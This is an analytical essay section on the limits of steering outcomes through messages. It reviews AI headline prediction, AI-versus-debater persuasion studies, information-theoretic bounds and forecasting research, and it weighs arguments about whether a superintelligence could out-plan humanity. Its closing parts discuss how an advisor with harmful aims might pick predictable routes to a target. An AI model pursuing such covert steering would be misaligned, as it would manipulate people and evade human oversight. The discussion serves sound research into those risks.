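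Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 72.1% of the 2,892 pairs, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 53.7%. When Jung and An trained the small model on clicks from earlier tests, it was right on 86.5%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 83.2% after similar training. Examples in the prompt helped much less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on 71.2% when it was shown the ten most similar pairs from earlier tests and their winners.

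The untrained models seem to have been partly wrong about what readers respond to. In one pair of headlines about Batman's mental health, both Opus 5.5 and the small model chose the one that ended with "What gives?" It was clicked by 0.27% of visitors, compared with 1.20% for the other. Across all the pairs, headlines with a question mark tended to lose, but the untrained small model preferred them. Training on behaviour doesn't always fix such errors. In a test on how long people watch short videos, a model trained on viewing records was right only 56.2% of the time, not far above chance.

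The headline archive is public, and Upworthy's site published only the winners, so a model might have memorized them. To check, Jung and An gave the small model the first half of each of 600 headlines. It completed one exactly, and it recalled winners no more often than losers. They did not run this check on Opus 5.5, so memorization may have contributed to its 72.1%.

Simulating more readers does not necessarily help. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compares a panel of ten invented readers with a single generic reader on Upworthy headlines, and Jung and An report that the panel ranked the headlines less accurately. They also cite *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), in which uncorrected simulated clicks reproduced 39% of the real effect of phrasing a headline as a question.

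Whole web pages have proved harder to predict than headlines. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash predict which version of a page would win, using screenshots from 330 real tests. Its score was 14% of the way from chance to perfect, or about 57% correct if each version is equally likely to win. In the half of the tests with statistically significant results, the score was too uncertain to rule out guessing.

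### Converting accuracy into steering

Suppose a test compares two messages, and the target is for readers to see the one that performs better. The base rate is 50%, so the steering factor is the share of correct picks divided by one half, and it can be at most 2.

| Advisor | Correct picks | Steering factor | Steering in bits | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, headlines | 53.7% | 1.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
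| Gemini 3 Flash, web pages | 57% | 1.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Opus 5.5, headlines | 72.1% | 1.44 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on clicks, headlines | 86.5% | 1.73 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The last column assumes that scores and effects are jointly normal and that the pairs are a random sample. The share of correct picks is then 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Jung and An chose the headline pairs with the clearest differences, which are the easiest to predict. When choosing among all the headlines in a test, the trained model picked the most-clicked one 46.1% of the time. Tests had about four headlines on average, and with exactly four this success rate implies a ρ of about 0.5. That figure may be too low, because click counts are noisy and the best headline doesn't always get the most clicks. The true ρ for ordinary headlines probably lies between 0.5 and 0.91.

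This range matters a great deal when the advisor has many messages to choose from. In the ten-bit example with a one-in-10,000 target, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 made success eight times as likely. Applying that figure to headlines also assumes that there are 1,024 independent headlines and that the predictor works as well for extremely rare effects as for common ones.

GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 is even harder to convert into bits of steering. The same advisor would have about nine of its ten bits if 0.85 were the correlation among messages on a single occasion, but none if the correlation came entirely from differences between experiments.

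### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion directly. In text conversations, an AI system or a human tried to move participants towards one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those from a chat about a neutral topic.

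The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

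| Persuader | Number of people | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

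The AI's lead seems to come from the number of claims it makes. If it had been much better at foreseeing which claims would move a particular person, it should have kept some of its lead when it was limited to as many claims as a human. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

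Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations, and none requires foresight. Each claim may persuade a little, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include an argument that suits the listener. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of suiting the listener, the chance that at least one does is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37, even though the persuader doesn't know which claim will work.

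The AI also took the same general approach with everyone. The researchers told it to provide information, a strategy that earlier work had found effective. This is closer to sending a good fixed message than to reading the outcome map. The effects in the table aren't steering factors, because they are measured against a neutral chat, not a randomly chosen persuasive message.

A conversation also lets a persuader adapt to each reply, which an advisor with a single message can't do. The AI's conversations averaged 6.5 turns without the limits and 6.4 with them, so it had about as many chances to adapt. Its effect still fell by 4.2 points, so adaptation alone can't explain its lead. The experiment doesn't show how much adaptation contributed, because every persuader could adapt. Researchers could measure this by having an AI send some participants a prepared text of the same length and comparing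 the results with those of live conversations.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI again used the same strategy with everybody, explaining what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

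### Poor foresight or similar messages

An advisor's choice of message may achieve little because the advisor can't tell which messages would have more effect, or because the messages hardly differ in effect. Under the normal model, the gain over a random choice is ρ times the average top score times the standard deviation of the true effects, so a low ρ can produce the same gain as a small spread of effects.

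Suppose a campaign picks the top-scoring letter out of 32, where the top score averages 2.07, and gains one percentage point of support. The letters' effects may have a standard deviation of 5 points and ρ may be only 0.1, in which case a perfect predictor would gain ten points. Or the standard deviation may be half a point and ρ may be 1, in which case the advisor already predicts perfectly and the campaign could gain more only with better letters.

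The gain from picking the better of two headlines depends on how much their click rates differ. In the Batman pair, always showing the better headline raises the click rate from an average of 0.735% to 1.20%, a steering factor of 1.63. If two headlines have click rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, an advisor with perfect foresight achieves a factor of only 1.05.

Noisy measurements make the problem worse, because they make even perfect predictions look poor. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people, or about 800 people per advertisement. Suppose two advertisements, each shown to 800 people, lead about half of them to support the candidate, and one is truly better by a percentage point. The worse one will come out ahead about a third of the time, so a forecaster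 who always knew which was better would seem right only about two-thirds of the time.

The near-chance results for political practitioners therefore don't by themselves show that they lack insight. The lack of correlations in the gym study is equally ambiguous without an estimate of how much the programmes' true effects differed.

Researchers can estimate that spread by testing each message on many people and subtracting the variance due to sampling error. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 2.2 points and each has a standard error of 2 points, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(2.2² − 2²), or about 0.9 points.

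A more direct design has the advisor rank the messages, then tests them all on one group of people. It then randomly assigns new people to receive a random message, the advisor's top choice or the message that did best in the first test. Suppose the random message persuades 10% of the people who receive it and the advisor's choice persuades 10.2%. If the earlier winner also persuades about 10.2%, the messages probably differ little in their average effect. If it persuades 14%, the advisor missed a large difference. The second test needs new people because the winner's result in the first test was probably due partly to luck.

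Even this design compares only average effects. Two letters that each persuade 5% of readers may persuade the same people or entirely different people, so an advisor with perfect foresight could persuade anywhere from 5% to 10% by choosing the right letter for each reader. An experiment that sends each person one letter gives the same averages in both cases, because it doesn't show how the same reader would have responded to the other letter.

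The researchers could add a group in which the advisor uses what it knows about each person to pick a message for them. If this group does better than the people who got the best single message, then different messages suit different people, and the advisor can partly tell which message suits whom. If it does no better, the advisor may lack the right facts about the people, or the same message may work best for everyone.

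Jung and An's work on news clicks suggests that knowing a reader's history can help a model predict their choices. Claude Sonnet had to identify which article in a list a reader had clicked. It was right 28.7% of the time without the reader's history and 38.1% with it, compared with 21.8% by chance. The articles covered different subjects, though, so the gain may reflect which subjects readers like rather than which wording persuades them.

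## Long causal chains and correcting course along the way

After someone reads an advisor's message, other things usually have to happen before the advisor gets the outcome it wants. If a campaign letter wins a vote, the vote still has to change the result, the winner has to keep a promise, and the new law has to work. The letter can lose most of its influence over what the law achieves even if none of these steps is chaotic.

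### Ten whispers

Suppose ten people stand in a line. The advisor whispers "yes" or "no" to the first, each person whispers the word to the next, and the last says it aloud. Each person swaps the word for its opposite one time in ten. The target is for the last person to say "yes". The message budget is one bit, and a word chosen at random leads to the target half the time.

An advisor that always whispers "yes" succeeds when the number of swaps is even. With n people, the probability of this is (1 + 0.8^n)/2, the same as the probability of judging an XOR of n inputs correctly when each guess about an input is wrong one time in ten.

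| People in the line | Chance of "yes" | Steering in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.02 |

An advisor that foresaw every swap would always succeed, because it would whisper "no" whenever an odd number of swaps was coming. The whole shortfall of 44.6 percentage points therefore comes from imperfect foresight.

Now suppose that instead of swapping the word on purpose, each person forgets it one time in five and tosses a coin to decide what to say. Half of these tosses give the forgotten word, so each person still passes on the wrong word one time in ten, and an advisor that always whispers "yes" still succeeds 55.4% of the time. The whisper reaches the end only if nobody forgets it, which happens 10.7% of the time. Otherwise the last coin toss determines the final word, whichever word the advisor whispered.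 Even an advisor that foresaw every lapse and every toss would therefore succeed only 55.4% of the time, so the whole shortfall is overlap loss.

The two lines differ in what each person would have said after hearing the other word, and measuring how often each person gets the word wrong wouldn't reveal that difference. A clerk who misreads a form is like a person in the first line, and an election that ends a programme whatever the letter said is like a coin toss in the second.

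### Why later links cannot add steering

The general rule behind the table is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It covers any chain in which each state depends on the earlier ones only through the state just before it. Information about the message can't grow along such a chain.

A version for steering factors takes one line. Write P for probabilities under the advisor's choice and Q for probabilities under a random message. Suppose that at some point in the chain no state x is more than r times as likely under P as under Q. Then for any state y at the next point,

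P(y) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x) ≤ r · Σ P(y|x) · Q(x) = r · Q(y), summed over all x.

So no later state is more than r times as likely either, and the largest possible steering factor cannot rise from one link to the next. It can fall even without randomness. If the commuter takes the same road whether the text reads "north" or "north-east", nothing later in the chain can depend on which of the two her friend chose.

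The one-line proof uses the same P(y|x) in both sums, so each link must work the same way whether the advisor or a coin toss picked the message. An advisor that foresees the swaps breaks this condition. It whispers "yes" 55.4% of the time, hardly more often than a coin would, yet the last person always says "yes". The inequality applies to this advisor only if the starting state includes the coming swaps. Each combination of whisper and swaps that can occur with the advisor is then exactly twice as likely as with a random whisper, and this factor of 2 lasts to the end of the line.

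### Simulating a chain with an imperfect model

If an advisor simulates a chain before choosing its message, errors in its model add to the uncertainty. The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn to act from rewards), puts an upper bound on how much they add. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

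*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) contains a version for a fixed number of steps. Suppose that, from any state, the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most ε. If the simulation starts in the true state, then after H steps its probability for any event is off by at most

min(1, Hε).

To see why, we can picture the simulation running alongside reality, matched as closely as the probabilities allow. If they have agreed so far, they diverge at the next step with probability at most ε, so the probability that they have diverged by step H is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is never more than Hε. With a one-step error of 1%, the two formulas give 9.6% and 10% after ten steps, and 63% and 100% after a hundred, when the second bound is no longer informative. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual versions of the lemma overestimate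 how such errors compound and derives one that cannot be tightened.

The original lemma concerns the total reward over all steps. If the error at step t can reach tε, the errors over H steps can add up to about εH²/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. According to the survey, this is why some researchers run learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. If an advisor cares only about the final outcome, the error it faces grows linearly with the horizon.

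Suppose the advisor's estimate of each message's chance of success is off by at most E. The message with the highest estimate then has a chance of success at most 2E below that of the best message, because its own estimate may be E too high and the best message's E too low. If one-step errors of 1% add up over ten steps, E is 10% and 2E is 20 percentage points. That bound is worthless for a target with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. For 2E to be no larger than the base rate, the one-step error could be at most five in a million. This is the worst case, though, and errors that are the same for every message don't affect the choice.

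Learned models often go wrong much sooner than the lemma suggests. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this to the one-step error itself rather than to its accumulation. Suppose the commuter takes either the bridge or a second bridge further downstream. A model trained to minimise the average squared distance from her true position would place her halfway between them, in the river. Even so, ε is 1, the largest possible value, because the model assigns all its probability to a place where she never is.

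### What success at long tasks implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) answers the converse question of how good a system's model must be if the system succeeds at long tasks. The answer applies to agents that see the full state of their environment and act at every step. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n subgoals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between several such series. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

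Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices then determine P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof extracts this estimate from the agent's choices between either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to choose between getting a particular result at most 30 times in 100 tries and getting it more than 30 times. Its choice indicates which is more likely, and a series of such choices narrows down P.

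For a transition with a probability P of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 25 percentage points if the agent succeeds at depth 10, 7.5 at depth 100 and 2.4 at depth 1,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have this probability right to within about 7 points at depth 1,000. But if P is 0.1%, the error at depth 100 can be 0.47 points, almost five times P, so the agent may know nothing about the rare events on which an unlikely target often depends.

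Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent's choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities if it pursues only immediate results. They tested the extraction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that agents can only partly observe.

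The theorem assumes success at many different goals. An advisor with a single target may need to know much less, like the AI system that only had to know which database shipped without a password. An accurate world model in this sense is also not the same as foresight. An advisor that knows each person in the line swaps the word exactly one time in ten has every transition probability right, but it still gets its way only 55.4% of the time. The same knowledge is far more useful to an agent that acts at every step, because it can see each swap and respond.

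### Human forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022.

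They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. For comparison, they scored a forecast that gave every country the average rate of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Share that changed | Score of base-rate forecast | Forecasters' score |
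|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, experts | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Borders, all forecasters | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The forecasters' errors grew with the horizon, but so did those of the base-rate forecast, because almost nothing changes over a few years and anyone who predicts no change scores well. Growing errors alone therefore don't show that the forecasters lost foresight. A better measure is how far they improved on the base rate. Nuclear experts' error was about two thirds lower than the base rate's at ten years and half lower at 25. For borders, the improvement was about a third at five and ten years but only an eighth at 25, and experts did no better than other forecasters.

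Averaging many people's forecasts helped most for predictions 25 years ahead, so some of the individual error at that range was noise in people's judgments that a better forecaster could avoid.

These results rest on few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. In Tetlock's earlier work, which mostly looked one to five years ahead, experts struggled to beat base rates when predicting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions.

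History also runs only once, so we can't tell from the outcome whether forecasters who scored better judged the risk better or were lucky. In 1997, the nuclear experts thought a nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and they scored better because none happened. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have averaged 0.85 on their 10- and 25-year forecasts and the others 0.73, where lower is better.

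Many old forecasts are hard to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an article from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise by 55% from 1975 to 2000, to 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast gave no margin of error, so we could call it a success or a failure. In other cases, the article notes, nobody can check the outcome because the information is secret or an agency has stopped collecting the figures.

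The successful forecasts relied on lasting conditions, such as a country's rivalries and engineering capacity, which few messages would have changed. An expert could expect North Korea to test a bomb without knowing which message, if any, would have prevented it.

### Renewing the advice

An advisor needs less foresight if it can send another message later. Suppose it can whisper again after the ninth person has passed on the word, directly to the tenth. Only one swap can now come between the advisor and the target, so the last person says "yes" 90% of the time. The advisor doesn't have to know what the ninth person said. If it could only tell the tenth person to keep the word or reverse it, it would have to hear the ninth person's word first, but it still wouldn't have to predict the first nine swaps.

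This advisor has sent two bits instead of one. In general, n messages of k bits each allow 2^(nk) different sequences. The proof of the 2^k limit applies if we treat the whole sequence as one message, so the limit becomes 2^(nk), or 1/p if that is smaller. This limit holds even if the advisor waits to see the effect of each message before choosing the next.

Suppose the commuter has to pass ten junctions. At each one, a road crew closes one of two turns at random shortly before she arrives, and a single wrong turn makes her miss the train. If her friend has to text all ten turns before she leaves home, she catches the train one time in 1,024. If he can see which turn is open as she approaches each junction and texts her then, she always catches it. If he is right about each turn only 90% of the time, she catches the train 34.9% of the time, which is a steering factor of 357.

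The friend sends ten bits in all three cases, so the limit is always 1,024. Texting late doesn't raise the limit, but it lets him get close to it while looking only one junction ahead. Counting only the bits in a single text would give a limit of 2, which greatly understates his influence.

### The data-rate theorem

Engineers have worked out how often an advisor has to speak to hold an unstable system steady. In the simplest model, the state is a single number that changes at each step:

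next state = a · state + push + disturbance.

If a is above 1 and nobody pushes, the state's distance from zero grows by a factor of a at each step. The advisor acts as an observer, which sees the state and sends R bits per step to the recipient, a controller that chooses the push. By the data-rate theorem, they can keep the state from growing without limit if R is greater than log2|a|, but not if R is smaller. Each step stretches the range of states that the controller considers possible by a factor of |a|, and each message narrows that range to one of 2^R parts, so the range shrinks only if 2^R is greater than |a|.

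Suppose the state is multiplied by a = 1.5 at each step, so that R must exceed 0.58 bits, and no disturbance is larger than 1. The controller knows that the state lies between −8 and 8, and the observer reports in one bit that it is positive. The range from 0 to 8 grows to 0 to 12, a push of −6 moves it to −6 to 6, and the disturbance can widen it to −7 to 7. Further rounds narrow the range towards −4 to 4. If the state started at exactly zero and nobody pushed, ten disturbances could drive it 113 away. The observer prevents this by using one bit per step, ten in all, to report which side of zero the state is on, and it doesn't have to foresee any of the disturbances.

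Disturbances in real systems may occasionally be enormous. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the controller then needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 possible messages at each step, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down. One bit is therefore enough whenever a is at least 1 and less than 2. Most bits report the sign of the state, but now and then one reports whether the state has left its expected range. If it has, the controller stops pushing and checks wider and wider ranges until it finds the state again.

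Each push changes the state that the observer reports next, so the chain forms a loop and the ordinary data-processing inequality no longer applies. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, proved a version for loops that counts only the information passing from the state to the pushes. That information can't exceed the total average length of the messages in bits, so an advisor can't get around this limit by reacting to its own earlier effects.

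An advisor can't use messages to correct for what happens after the last one. Whispering to the tenth person, for example, works only 90% of the time, because that person may still swap the word. The same problem arises in *Rate-limited control of systems with uncertain gain*, where Kostina, Peres and colleagues let the growth factor vary at random from step to step, so the controller has to choose its push before it knows how much the state will grow. The required data rate rises without limit as the variance of the growth factor approaches 1, and no data rate is enough when the variance is 1 or more.

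### Recipients who pursue the goal themselves

An advisor can also leave the corrections to the recipient. Suppose the friend texts the commuter the name of a station, and she can see for herself which turns are open. If the city has 1,024 stations, the name takes ten bits, the same as directions for ten turns. She reaches the station he names every time, whereas a random name would lead her to his target one time in 1,024. The best fixed message therefore achieves the full steering factor of 1,024, and evidence about the day's traffic adds nothing. He does need to know that she can find her way and will go where he suggests.

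The recipient's skill matters most when a task has many steps. A plan with ten steps that each fail one time in ten works 34.9% of the time. If the recipient notices and repairs nine failures in ten, each step fails one time in a hundred, and the plan works 90.4% of the time. A capable recipient can also change the plan. Richens and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is either to repair a broken machine or to tell an engineer about it. If the repair looks too difficult, the robot can find the engineer, which a robot with only a list of repair steps could not do.

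With a k-bit message, an advisor can select among at most 2^k goals, however capable the recipient is. After a one-bit message, the recipient may do something the advisor could never have planned, but the advisor has chosen between only two courses of action. If the recipient asks questions along the way, the bits in the answers count towards k too.

A misunderstood goal is harder to correct than a wrong turn. If the city has two stations called Central, the commuter may follow the route perfectly to the wrong one, and she will see nothing on the road that reveals the mistake. People also abandon goals over longer periods, as they change their minds or leave their jobs. A goal that survives each year with 99% probability has a 78% chance of lasting 25 years, but at 90% a year the chance is 7%. The advisor still has to foresee how long its recipients and their successors will keep wanting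 the same thing.

Sometimes the recipients already have a suitable goal, like the researchers and companies in wedrifid's story, who would have developed the new energy technology for their own reasons. But if a recipient already wants the target, an advisor can do little to make it more likely. If the commuter would catch her train on 95 mornings in 100 whatever her friend texted, he could raise her chance of catching it by a factor of at most 1.05. And if he wanted her to miss it, she would correct for his bad directions as she would for any other error.

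## Whether more capable advisors close the gap

Greater capability closes only the part of the gap that comes from ignorance. A better traffic feed or a better understanding of how the commuter reacts to his four texts would help her friend choose among them. But these wouldn't help on a morning when no route is clear, and they couldn't warn him of a random breakdown that hasn't happened yet.

### Ignorance, randomness and overlap

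Overlap loss remains whatever the advisor learns. Foresight loss has two sources. The first is that some of what decides the outcome is random or hidden from everyone, so even an advisor that made the best possible use of every fact anyone could obtain before sending the message would fall short of perfect foresight. The second is the advisor's own ignorance, which better data, models or computation can remove.

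The ten-bit advisor with a one-in-10,000 target has a predictor correlation, ρ, of 0.5. If half of the variance in the messages' effects comes from later events that nobody can foresee, ρ can never exceed √0.5, or about 0.7.

| Advisor | Chance of success | Steering in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 10.24% | 10 |
| Perfect foresight | 9.73% | 9.93 |
| Best use of all obtainable facts (ρ = 0.7) | 2.9% | 8.2 |
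| Present advisor (ρ = 0.5) | 0.90% | 6.5 |

If the advisor knew everything that can be foreseen, its chance of success would more than triple. That would close only about a fifth of the gap to the 2^k limit in percentage points, because unforeseeable events account for 6.8 of the 9.3 missing points. Measured in bits, it would close about half the gap.

Better tools can turn a hidden fact into one the advisor could learn. A camera in the tunnel shows the friend a jam he couldn't see before, and a clever engineer may invent a better camera. Only randomness that enters after the advisor sends the message is sure to remain unpredictable.

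### What each improvement buys

In a chaotic system, improving precision by a given factor extends the forecast by a fixed amount. The research group AI Impacts calculated in *You can’t predict a game of pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. A player who measures the launch five times more precisely can predict one more bounce.

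| Obstacle | Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling map | One more binary digit known | One more step at full steering |
| Pinball | Five times the precision | One more bounce |
| Temperature errors that double daily | Ten times the accuracy | 3.3 more days |
| XOR of 100 other inputs | Error per input falls from 1% to 0.1% | Success rises from 56.6% to 90.9% |
| Ten people who may swap a whisper | First swap foreseen | Success rises from 55.4% to 56.7% |
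| Same | Last swap foreseen | Success rises from 90% to 100% |
| Ten people who may forget a whisper | Any | None |
| Noisy scores, one-in-10,000 target | ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.7 bits of steering |
| Same | ρ rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.3 bits of steering |

An improvement in prediction can help more when the advisor already predicts well. In the line of whisperers, an advisor that foresees only one swap gains almost nothing, because the other nine can still reverse the word. An advisor that already foresees nine swaps gains ten percentage points by foreseeing the tenth.

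For noisy scores, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the chance of success by 3.2 and adds 2.0 percentage points. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies the chance by only 2.5 but adds 4.3 points, so whether the gains shrink or grow depends on whether they are measured as ratios or in percentage points. The second increase also requires more scores if the advisor raises ρ by averaging scores whose errors are independent. Starting from 0.5, it needs three scores to reach 0.71 and 13 to reach 0.9.

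### The case for lasting limits

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at nearly everything, even if it had unlimited thinking power and were limited only by the laws of physics. People could be close to the limit on a task because it is very easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nothing can do it well. Chaos makes some predictions hard in this way. Quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurement, and in a chaotic system even atom-sized uncertainty soon grows large enough to matter. Reducing the other errors extends how far ahead one can predict only logarithmically.

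Heninger and Johnson don't conclude that intelligence is useless against chaos. In simple chaotic systems, the statistics are predictable even when particular events aren't, just as a climate can be predictable when the weather on a given day isn't. In other chaotic systems, the statistics also change unpredictably.

They extend the argument to the brain. Single neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, but nobody has settled whether chaos carries uncertainty from atoms to behaviour. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how a person would respond to a message, and precise long-term control of that person would be harder. This would limit an advisor that needs one particular reader to react in one particular way much more than an advisor that writes to a million people and needs a few thousand of them to agree.

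AI Impacts explains in its wiki that such limits would matter for safety because a superintelligence would have little advantage over people if they were already near the ceiling on many important skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI systems.

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply a similar argument to long-range planning. They expect forecasting errors to grow with the horizon until even sophisticated models do no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence then helps most in a middle range, on questions that are too hard for a simple rule but still possible to answer. They also think an AI with long-term plans should be matched against people who have AI engineers and advisors of their own. They argue that an AI engineer would be far more useful than a human one, but that an AI chief executive would have little advantage.

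As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

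The test scores only weakly support a claim about machines. They reflect who enters each profession, which depends on ambition and social skill as well as intelligence, and they cover only the human range. A reader of the essay raised a more basic objection: an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that beats people, so the essay would have to show that none exists. Barak and Edelman say they have not proved their claims.

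The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made predictions that are easier to check. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider power, the ability to change one's environment, more important than intelligence. People have always gained power by using tools, and they can use AI the same way.

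### The case for large gains

A limit on prediction can lie far above human ability. The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos restricts what a superintelligence could do but argues that it could still outsmart humanity. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise see no reason for the ability to predict and steer the world to stop near the human level.

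Differences among people suggest that skill can extend foresight a long way. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors on these questions had doubled every month, the extra 240 days would have required about 256 times the precision. More likely, errors on many political questions don't grow exponentially as they do in weather forecasts, so better judgment and research can extend a forecast by months.

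An advisor can also choose plans that don't depend on things it can't predict. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied to Heninger that people would ask a well-behaved oracle for such plans instead of asking it to predict unpredictable things. An advisor with harmful aims could make the same kind of plans.

Suppose an advisor has 1,024 messages whose effects it predicts with ρ = 0.3, and another 32 whose effects it predicts with ρ = 0.9. The best-looking message of the 1,024 has an average effect of 0.97 standard deviations, and the best-looking of the 32 has an average effect of 1.86. The advisor hits the one-in-10,000 target about 0.32% of the time with the 32 messages, compared with 0.21% with the 1,024.

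This works only if the predictable messages have effects as large as the others. If the effects of the 32 predictable messages vary half as much, their average gain falls to 0.93, slightly below the gain from the 1,024. The advisor must also have more than one way to reach its target. An advisor that has to prevent one particular storm next month must predict the weather, but one that wants a harbour to close could look for a strike, a safety inspection or a software fault that it can predict.

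The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Chaos can put particular targets out of reach however capable the advisor is, but an advisor with a broad aim still gains from greater capability because it finds more predictable ways to achieve that aim. Neither argument shows how much of the world's uncertainty is due to ignorance.

### AI forecasters catch up with people

Forecasting tournaments give some evidence, because they compare forecasters of very different skill on the same questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Epoch AI notes that models therefore can't have seen the answers in training. The "dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and economic indicators. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms,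 and often require judgment about one-off events.

*How well can large language models predict the future*, the institute's earlier update on the benchmark, describes a past disagreement about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for evidence and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the difference could easily be chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. AI systems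 had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

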